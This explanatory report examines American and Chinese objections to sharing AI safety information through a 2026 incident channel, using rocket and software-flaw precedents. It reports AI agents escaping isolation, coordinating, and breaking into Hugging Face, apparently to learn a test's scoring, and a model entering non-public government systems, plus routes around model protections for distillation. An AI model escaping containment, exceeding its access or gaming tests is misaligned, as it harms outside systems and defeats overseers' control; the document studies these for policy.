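# National security objections to sharing AI safety information with rival states

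## What the United States and China might share, and who objects

AI safety information is knowledge about how AI systems fail, how people misuse them, and how to prevent both. It includes test results, safeguards, safety research and incident reports, which describe particular events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. American officials, legislators and analysts have argued over whether to share this knowledge with China since at least 2024, when the two governments held talks on AI risk in Geneva. The question became practical in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. American critics of sharing fear that safety reports would show Chinese developers how to build stronger AI, help Chinese state programs or supply propaganda. Chinese officials and experts worry about secrecy, data law,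 and the use of safety talks to hold China back.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual records. Suppose the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry. An official in Washington would know that an American company's model was inside a Chinese government computer, and that Chinese defenders who found it could easily take it for espionage. The official could keep quiet, or admit the intrusion and call it an accident. The admission could also include how to fix the vulnerability, how the company had been testing the model, or why the model entered the system. Each added detail would give Beijing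 more to act on and learn from. A Chinese official would face the same choice if a Chinese model accidentally entered an American government system.

### The incident channel

On 20 September 2026, days before a summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, his reason was that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as in any other cross-border activity. He did not explain how the mechanism would work. China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their existing trade consultations,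 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so economic officials are in charge of the subject on both sides.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published one in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own version the next day.

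The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), nearly match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by" November, and a communication channel "for SI incidents". The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November, and a channel "for AI incidents". The difference may be only in vocabulary, since super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, and an "SI incident" need not involve a superhuman machine. But the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and the Chinese text does not use it. The two governments have not yet settled on a name for the technology, let alone a definition of an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence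 dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the American text does not define one.

Bessent's description of the threshold has changed. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. In a speech on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he spoke of prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a nation's own models. The November wording includes serious incidents that do not threaten national security, but it leaves out dangers that one country discovers in the other's models and dangers not tied to any particular country's models. It also does not specify who should report when a person in a third country misuses a Chinese model that anyone can download.

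A week later, EconoTimes found nothing in either government's statements on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what the recipient of an alert should do. The same article cited Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. In China, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026) identified the main disagreement as who decides that a threat is serious, with Beijing insisting on reciprocity so that Washington cannot set the threshold alone. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) listed private-sector involvement among the missing pieces. Companies will usually know about an incident before any ministry does.

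It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the channel or a separate round of the dialogue. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal guardrails but had not gone into what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Officials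 may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The principle they made public concerns military force, and does not define an incident or assign anyone to answer the channel. As late as 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the principle would work.

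### Four kinds of information

People on both sides of this argument tend to speak of "sharing safety information" as one act. It is at least four, and they disclose very different amounts. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, makes a convenient case. In July 2026, as Lim and Kok recount, a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked it. American officials could have told Beijing any of the following that week:

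1. A bare warning: AI agents belonging to an American company are attacking outside systems, nobody in government ordered it, and the company is trying to stop them. This gives away the fact of the failure, and the fact that the company has agents capable of such an attack.
2. Advice for defenders: which traffic to block, which passwords to change, which software flaw to patch. This gives away the flaw. The recipient can repair it at home and can also exploit it against anyone who has not.
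3. Test methods and results: how the developer examined the agents beforehand, on which tasks, and how they scored. This gives away what the models can do and where the tests are blind.
4. Technical causes and safeguards: what in the agents' training led them to attack, how they got past their containment, and what the company changed to prevent a repetition. This comes closest to describing how the system was built.

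Most of the American objections are to sharing test methods and results, technical causes, and safeguards. The main concern is capability leakage, which occurs when safety information also helps the recipient build or use more powerful AI. A two-sentence warning seems unlikely to leak much of that knowledge. The fear of propaganda applies even to short warnings, because admitting a failure embarrasses the sender even when the admission contains little technical detail.

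The September agreement covers only part of the list. A channel for incidents carries warnings and perhaps advice. In his speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, which belongs with test methods. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not include that item, so for now it is an American expectation. Neither government has publicly offered to explain the technical causes of its companies' failures. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow also cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

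Opening the channel, exchanging test suites and handing over safeguards therefore each need a separate argument. In practice, though, they are hard to keep separate. Someone who receives a bare warning will want to know how the sender can be sure it was an accident and whether it could happen again. An honest answer to either question soon involves tests and causes, so an official who means to send only a warning needs to decide beforehand how much to disclose.

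### Who objects and who supports

A China hawk is someone who treats the Chinese government as a strategic adversary and favours strict limits on what it can obtain from the United States. The label is loose, and not everyone it is applied to accepts it. Whether someone is a hawk does not reliably predict their position on the incident channel, partly because several of the best-known positions concern something other than safety information.

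The administration that proposed the channel does not regard China as a partner in AI. Earlier in September, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In May, he had doubted that there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). For Bessent, then, the American lead makes talking safe. He is also one of the few people on the hawkish side of the debate who have spoken directly about sharing safety information, and he supports sharing at least alerts and testing practice.

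Another position is to accept talks but reject binding international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, endorsed dialogue after the summit but wrote, in a passage Stan quoted, that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He objects to outside control over American AI. That objection does not settle what American officials may tell Beijing, and a voluntary warning system is compatible with everything he wrote.

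The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the body in Congress most closely identified with a hard line on China, is often invoked in this debate. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, covered the company's app, its alleged copying of American models and its access to American chips. Those findings bear on how far to trust a Chinese recipient of safety information, but they are not a position on incident reports and don't show whether the committee would support sending China a warning.

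Similar caution applies to advocates of export controls, the laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. They mainly want to keep China's supply of advanced chips smaller than America's, and can still want Beijing to know when a model has escaped. The administration holds both positions. It tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Huxiu reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda of the September talks. The accusations of model theft are a separate matter. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, and judged that it had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the charge "groundless",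 Lim and Kok reported. Distillation involves questioning a model many thousands of times and doesn't require incident reports, though the episode has not helped trust between the two countries.

House Democrats asked for a channel before Bessent proposed one in public. On 18 September Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 colleagues wrote to him and to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Their letter, summarised in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), called for a standing crisis line for use in emergencies and "to report anomalous events". That phrase would cover near misses and odd behaviour well short of a national security threat, so the Democrats' threshold is lower than the one Bessent described two days later. They also wanted American and Chinese researchers to discuss AI safety, which would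 be difficult without some exchange about tests and causes. After the party won Congress in November, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued for continuing the dialogue on grounds of self-interest, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

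Chinese opinion is divided along different lines. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, welcomed the American proposal because it requires both sides only to admit to shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. But Beijing has objected to safety measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem. Chinese law may also limit what the country's officials and companies can send. "Important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, needs official clearance to leave the country. In the autumn of 2026, two Chinese ministries also proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's export-control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).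 The ministries cited the risk that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly, and said that normal international exchanges could continue.

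## Checking whether a safety report reveals how to build stronger AI

To explain why an AI system failed, its developer usually has to describe how the system works. A rival may lack some of that knowledge and can use it to build a stronger system as well as a safer one. A sender who is ahead therefore gives up part of the lead in the hope that the rival's systems will cause fewer accidents. This capability-leakage objection applies even if the rival acts in good faith, because a Chinese engineer who read an American safety report only to prevent accidents would still learn whatever else was in it.

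The objection fails if the report doesn't describe the system in depth, if the rival already knows what the report contains, or if the knowledge is useless outside the system that failed. The likelihood of each depends on the kind of safety work.

### Which safety work leaks most

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four risks of working on AI safety with a rival. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular, which matters most to a country in the lead. It may expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For instance, a joint study of how AI could attack computer networks might require each side to describe its own networks. Finally, it may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden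 way in) in software that both sides will use.

The paper rates two areas of work as easier to share. One is verification, meaning methods for checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Such a check confirms or refutes something one side has already stated, so it rarely teaches anyone how to build a better model. But inspectors in a data centre could take note of its hardware and security, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance, so the paper suggests developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. The other area is protocols, or written procedures and standards, which mostly set down what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which the September agreement still lacks and which would be among the safest things for the two governments to negotiate.

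Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A shared computing cluster can train dangerous models as easily as safe ones. Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, don't directly improve its abilities, but anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can use a good test of that skill as a target. Testers also need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and those techniques also work outside the test. The paper's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which markedly improved models' results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. Tests for false or biased content carry much less of this risk.

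Bessent hopes to exchange best practices for testing models before release. That could mean a protocol, such as an agreement between the two governments that developers should test every new model for hacking skills. It could also mean sharing evaluations, such as the hacking tasks and the techniques for getting a model to solve them.

Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on argument, didn't measure what any rival had learned from a past exchange, and set aside the specific benefits of cooperation. They also focused more on joint research than on incident reports. A company that reports its own failure already knows what the report contains, so only the recipient can gain capability from it. For an incident-reporting channel, the rival's relative gain is therefore a bigger worry than a general advance of the technology.

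Their example of safety work that also improved performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this worked with modern neural networks. Part of their motive was safety, since people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had mostly just continued whatever text a user typed. The company reported that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in the same way, came out at the end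 of that year, and the method became a standard step in making models useful.

An official deciding in 2017 whether to share this technique with China would have struggled to judge its value, which is a real argument for caution. But the inventors had published it, and the paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite on its dual role in safety and capability came from a team at Peking University. This is the best-known case of safety research making AI more capable, and restrictions on government channels would not have stopped it because the research never went through one.

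### The Long March review

The closest precedent for a leak through an accident report involves rockets. On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B crashed seconds after lift-off, carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Chinese engineers blamed the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the device that measures which way a rocket is pointing, but some of the data the rocket had transmitted did not fit that explanation. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover the next launch, and the Chinese side asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to chair one. Engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker, joined, along with several European and retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in California in April and then in Beijing, with 22 Chinese participants there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003), a chronology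 of the affair for Congress.

On 10 May Loral faxed the reviewers' preliminary report to China without a licence and without showing it to the US government. According to Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) in *The Cox Committee Report*, the reviewers had pointed out that the Chinese explanation did not match the data, and had suggested that a different part of the guidance unit, the follow-up frame, might be at fault. Chinese engineers had already considered and dismissed that part. They began to investigate it about ten days after the fax arrived, and by October they had confirmed that it was at fault.

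American agencies disagreed about the damage. The CIA told the State Department in June 1996 that the report disclosed no significant missile know-how. The Defense Department's export-control office concluded in 1997 that the help would probably make Chinese rockets and ballistic missiles more reliable. Several agencies reviewed the matter together in 1998 and found that the report might have helped China discover the true fault sooner. They were most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure.

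A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded, in a declassified report released in May 1999, that Loral and Hughes had passed on know-how that made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. It judged that China could adapt the guidance unit for a planned road-mobile intercontinental missile. Circumstantial evidence supported the committee's view. China announced 44 corrections in April 1997, and the committee found that they covered every recommendation the reviewers had made. The Congressional Research Service noted that China's launch rockets are derived from its missiles, and that after the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row. Loral denied that its engineers had told China how to fix anything, and the successes could also have come from the Chinese engineers' own work.

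Lewis Franklin, a retired missile intelligence specialist, wrote the chapter on rockets in the assessment by Johnston and colleagues. He accepted that the review may have sped up the discovery, but objected to assuming that China would never have found the fault by itself. He called the inference about the road-mobile missile "overly speculative", because such a missile has to withstand stronger acceleration than a satellite launcher, as well as the shaking of road transport. An article published by the Arms Control Association went further and called many of the committee's technical facts "simply wrong", including dates and dimensions. A Chinese rebuttal, *Fabrication That Lacks Basic Knowledge of Science and Technology* (1999), maintained that China had developed its rockets independently, citing missiles from 1964 and a satellite from 1970. That history is a fair answer to the charge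 that China's space programme came from America, but it doesn't show whether Chinese engineers learned something in 1996.

The critics and the agencies had similar views on what might help China. The Stanford assessment's summary said that the reviewers' example of rigorous fault analysis and quality control might help China more than the specific information they passed on.

Loral settled with the government years later, in January 2002, for $20 million, without admitting or denying the charges. Its agreement with the U.S. Department of State required it to pay $14 million and spend $6 million on better export compliance. Hughes had by then sold its satellite business to Boeing, and the two companies settled 123 charges in March 2003 for $32 million, including $20 million in cash. The official notice, which SpaceNews published, shows that these charges also covered a 1995 launch failure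 and other dealings with China. In a joint statement that Boeing (2003) released, the companies acknowledged that Hughes should have obtained a licence before disclosing any launch failure analysis to Chinese nationals. The fines were for unlicensed disclosure, and their size does not indicate how much China gained.

The rocket case supports the objection most strongly when the shared information is a method. Keeping an AI agent from straying from its task makes it a better agent, just as keeping a rocket from crashing makes it a better rocket. If an American laboratory explained how it traces misbehaviour to its source, a Chinese laboratory could use the same method to make its own agents dependable enough for more kinds of work, including military work. But Loral's reviewers were diagnosing a Chinese rocket from Chinese data. An American incident report would describe a failure in an American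 system, so it would help a Chinese developer repair its models only to the extent that the two systems were alike.

Bucknall and colleagues describe an older case in which sharing worked better. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Some AI safeguards can be explained separately in the same way. For example, a developer can describe a rule that cuts off an agent's internet access after a suspicious command without describing the agent. Safeguards that are training methods, such as training on human feedback, are much harder to separate from the model.

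### Sorting a report on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach is a useful test because so much about it is now public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work inside OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI had been testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose American officials had written a full report for Beijing. Its contents would fall under the four earlier headings roughly like this:

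| Part of the report | What it would contain | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | The break-in, its scale, and the fact that nobody ordered it | Evidence that American agents can carry out a large joint intrusion, but no method for building such agents |
| Advice for defenders | Which passwords to cancel, what activity to look for, which flaw to repair | Protection for Chinese users of the platform, and a way to attack anyone who has not made the repair |
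| Test methods and results | The hacking tasks, the scoring system, the models tested and their scores | A yardstick for its own models, a target for training hacking skills, and knowledge of what the tests miss |
| Technical causes and safeguards | What in training made the agents so persistent, how they escaped isolation, what OpenAI changed | Clues to training persistent agents, and possible ways around OpenAI's containment |

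Some findings are useful for both safety research and building stronger AI. In a report that anyone can read online, Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. A safety researcher would read this as a warning about collective misbehaviour, but a developer could also read it as evidence that large groups of agents can do research that none of them could do alone, with some hints on how to organise the work. This may be the report's most useful finding for a rival's AI programme.

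One reply to the objection is that much of the information was coming out anyway. OpenAI described the breach at Black Hat, a security conference, and then published a report that mostly repeated the talk, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) covered the report and the outside investigation, which appeared the same week. After that, an official who repeated the published account to Beijing would have revealed nothing new.

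The reply is weaker for information that is recent or that a company withholds. Most of the agents on the message board had joined the attack by 11 July, and the independent report came out more than six weeks later, on 26 August. A warning would have been most useful in those weeks, but the advice for defenders would also have helped an attacker most then. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, apart from cuts they had marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not investigate earlier incidents during training.

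Future reports may reveal more. METR has urged companies to trace serious misbehaviour to the training and deployment conditions that produced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would make incident reports more useful for preventing accidents, but the reports would also disclose more about how American companies train their models. The capability-leakage objection is strongest for reports of this kind.

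Another reply is that a warning can leave out the causes. The operators of a Chinese network under attack need to know that the agents are out of control and who is trying to stop them, but not how the agents were trained. Early explanations are unreliable in any case. In the first weeks, The Decoder wrote that, by OpenAI's account, the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they had done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. The drawback of leaving out the causes is that a Chinese developer that knows only that American agents escaped cannot check whether its own agents would escape in the same way.

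### What export rules allow

American export law treats parts of such a report differently, depending partly on what is already public. The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that has military uses. Its rules generally do not cover information available to anyone on a public website, in a library or at an open conference, or research results that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish. Sharing unpublished technical information may require a licence, depending on what it describes, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen inside the United States can also count as an export.

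The State Department's rules on weapons and military services are stricter. In its settlement with the department, Loral accepted that helping a foreigner with a military item can require a licence even when all the information is public. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that Hughes and Boeing accepted the same principle. The reasoning is that an expert who picks out the relevant facts and applies them to a client's problem supplies something the client could not get from a library. Anyone may give a foreigner an encyclopedia article, but an experienced engineer who brings out the same article while discussing the foreigner's rocket may need a licence. At the first meeting of Loral's reviewers, however, a company manager told them that they could discuss anything in the public domain.

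An ordinary commercial AI model normally comes under the Commerce rules. OpenAI could therefore publish its account of the breach without a licence, but might need one to send unpublished details of the causes to a ministry in Beijing. The law thus makes publication easier than private disclosure to one government. This works well enough for general lessons about how agents misbehave, but badly for an unrepaired flaw, because publication would also reveal it to criminals.

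Congress can also move a technology from one set of rules to the other. After the Long March affair, it returned the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective March 1999. Johnston and colleagues reported that the State Department then advised universities that its controls on research satellites covered even textbooks, lectures and theses, and that some foreign customers no longer wanted to buy American satellites. If a leak through an AI safety report led Congress to move AI under the State Department's rules, American researchers could need a licence to discuss even published safety work with Chinese colleagues.

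## Judging what the recipient would do with the information

Many China hawks doubt that Chinese engineers would use an American safety report only to prevent accidents. They argue that the Chinese state can make any company or laboratory hand over what it receives, and that an official who gets a warning about a flaw can pass it to colleagues who break into American networks. They therefore think it hardly matters how mundane the report looks.

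This objection depends on the recipient's record. That record mostly concerns technology that Chinese companies allegedly took without permission, rather than information they received in confidence.

### The charges against DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the leading American ones and appeared to have cost little to build. On 16 April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published "DeepSeek Unmasked", a bipartisan report that accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted American chips.

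There is good evidence of where DeepSeek's user data goes, but little evidence of who reads it. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it stores user data in China. The cybersecurity firm Feroot Security found code in the login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. But the House Select Committee on China conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", as quoted in CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. The committee left that caveat out of its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), and accused DeepSeek of "covertly" funnelling data to the Chinese Communist Party.

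The press release also inflated the censorship finding. The committee had cited reports that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive subjects. The press release changed this to more than 85% of "DeepSeek's responses", which would include answers on every subject. There is little doubt that DeepSeek censors answers, since Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

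The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models through distillation. It relied on meetings with American companies and on a statement from OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had got around its protections to extract its models' reasoning. According to the committee, DeepSeek's staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts. The American companies were DeepSeek's competitors, but they were also the only ones able to see the traffic. The News reported that OpenAI was still complaining to the committee in February 2026 about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work.

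The chip charge is the weakest of the four as evidence of lawbreaking. The committee cited an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s. DeepSeek could have bought the H20s legally, because Nvidia had designed that model to comply with American rules and it needed no licence until April 2025, the month of the report. The estimated 10,000 H100s are harder to explain, because Washington had restricted that chip since 2022. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reported that Nvidia said it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. The article also quoted a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, against attributing DeepSeek's success to theft and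 propaganda. The institute credited the company with real breakthroughs.

The committee recommended tighter chip controls, more money for the office that enforces them, rewards for whistleblowers and a ban on Chinese models on government devices. It also wanted agencies to watch Chinese progress more closely. Its report opened with an unnamed American executive's opinion that the US lead was closer to three months than to 18. A year later, in testimony to the committee, Mahmood (2026), an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, cited a more careful estimate that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. When the lead is short, China has less to learn from the US, but each month of progress given away is a larger share of the lead.

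### The distillation dispute

By 2026 the accusations covered much more of the Chinese industry. Lawfare reported that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, said in February that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added a safety argument. He wrote in a memorandum that distillation lets foreign companies strip the security protocols from the models they produce, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

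The most detailed version of the charge is the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). It describes a grey market of "transfer stations", middlemen who pass requests to American models and hide where the requests come from. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The agencies allege that Moonshot used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing that it was a MiniMax product. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believed that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not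 direct it.

China rejected all of this the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too, and the state newspaper China Daily repeated that claim in an August editorial, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026).

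The ministry's defence of distillation does not answer the agencies' main charge. The agencies had already accepted that the technique can be legitimate, and were objecting to disguised access that broke the American companies' terms. Chen and Li's other complaint, that the agencies provided no evidence, is stronger. The dates in the entry on DeepSeek are wrong. According to the agencies, DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but R1 had come out in January and neither American model came out before August. The mistake does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want to see the records behind the advisory.

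On 20 November 2026 the Select Committee published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committees repeated the distillation charge and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. But they focused mainly on American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Companies were adopting these models because they were cheap and good. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees' 12 recommendations included an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

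The committees devoted an annex of their joint report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Zhipu is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. An American official who sends technical safety advice to a Chinese ministry cannot control whether Zhipu's engineers see it.

This record supports the claim that Chinese companies will take valuable American technology and use false accounts to do it. None of these cases involved a safety report, so they do not show that anyone in China has misused one. The companies took products that their owners were trying to keep from them. A government that abuses a confidential warning risks receiving no more of them. In the Long March case, Chinese engineers used the shared failure analysis to repair a rocket, which was its stated purpose.

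### How China has handled reports of software flaws

The Microsoft Active Protections Program is a closer comparison. For years, Microsoft has given selected security firms, some of them Chinese, details of flaws in its products before it releases the repairs, so that the firms can protect their customers in time. This carries the same danger as advising defenders about an AI incident.

The clearest proven breach dates from 2012, when code for attacking a Windows flaw turned up on a Chinese website. Microsoft traced the code to information it had given its partners and expelled one of them, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Nobody showed that the Chinese government had been involved.

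Since September 2021 Chinese law has required makers of network products, which include most software and hardware that connects to the internet, to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The ministry also expects its partners to report flaws in other companies' software promptly. In December 2021 it suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, after an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j and told its American maintainers before the ministry. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced reports from the ministry's database to bodies that included an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. This shows that Chinese spies can obtain the reports, but whether they use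 them in attacks is a matter of inference. Microsoft judged in 2022 that the rule had "likely" contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws.

These suspicions intensified in July 2025, when hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft had told its security partners about several SharePoint flaws in stages from 24 June. It later found that attempts to exploit them had begun on 7 July, the day before it released fixes, which turned out to be incomplete. Microsoft blamed two groups that it linked to the Chinese state and a third based in China. Beijing denied involvement.

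The timing led several security researchers to suspect a leak from one of the partners, and Microsoft investigated. But the hackers could have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them from a Vietnamese researcher's demonstration of an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. When Microsoft confirmed in August that it had restricted Chinese partners, it declined to discuss what the investigation had found. Microsoft's attribution of the attacks to Chinese groups is a considered judgement by the company best placed to make one, but the leak from the warning programme remains a suspicion.

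Microsoft kept its Chinese partners but limited what it shares with them. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government no longer receive sample code showing how an attack works. They get a general written description instead, at the same time as the public gets the repair. An incident channel could follow the same rule, sending a bare warning at once and the details of any flaw only when a repair is ready. But if runaway American agents were already using an unrepaired flaw to enter Chinese hospitals, the hospitals would learn little from a bare warning about how to keep the agents out.

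The precedent may also understate the risk, because Microsoft worried that the companies it was dealing with might have to inform the state, while a message on the incident channel goes to the state directly. But the same worry applies in Beijing, because American agencies also keep some of the flaws they discover for intelligence work, after a formal review of whether to disclose them.

### Propaganda and standing

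An admission that American agents had broken into a foreign network would help Chinese officials who want other countries to buy Chinese AI or distrust American companies. It would be more quotable than a newspaper story because it would come from the American government.

Chinese state media already use American safety news in this way. In their article on the distillation advisory, Chen and Li of the state-run *Global Times* cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. They presented this as a sign that American restrictions were damaging safety testing. The article also included usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, showing that Chinese models had led American ones for 19 consecutive weeks. The objectors fear roughly this kind of article, which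 questions American conduct on safety and then reports Chinese market share.

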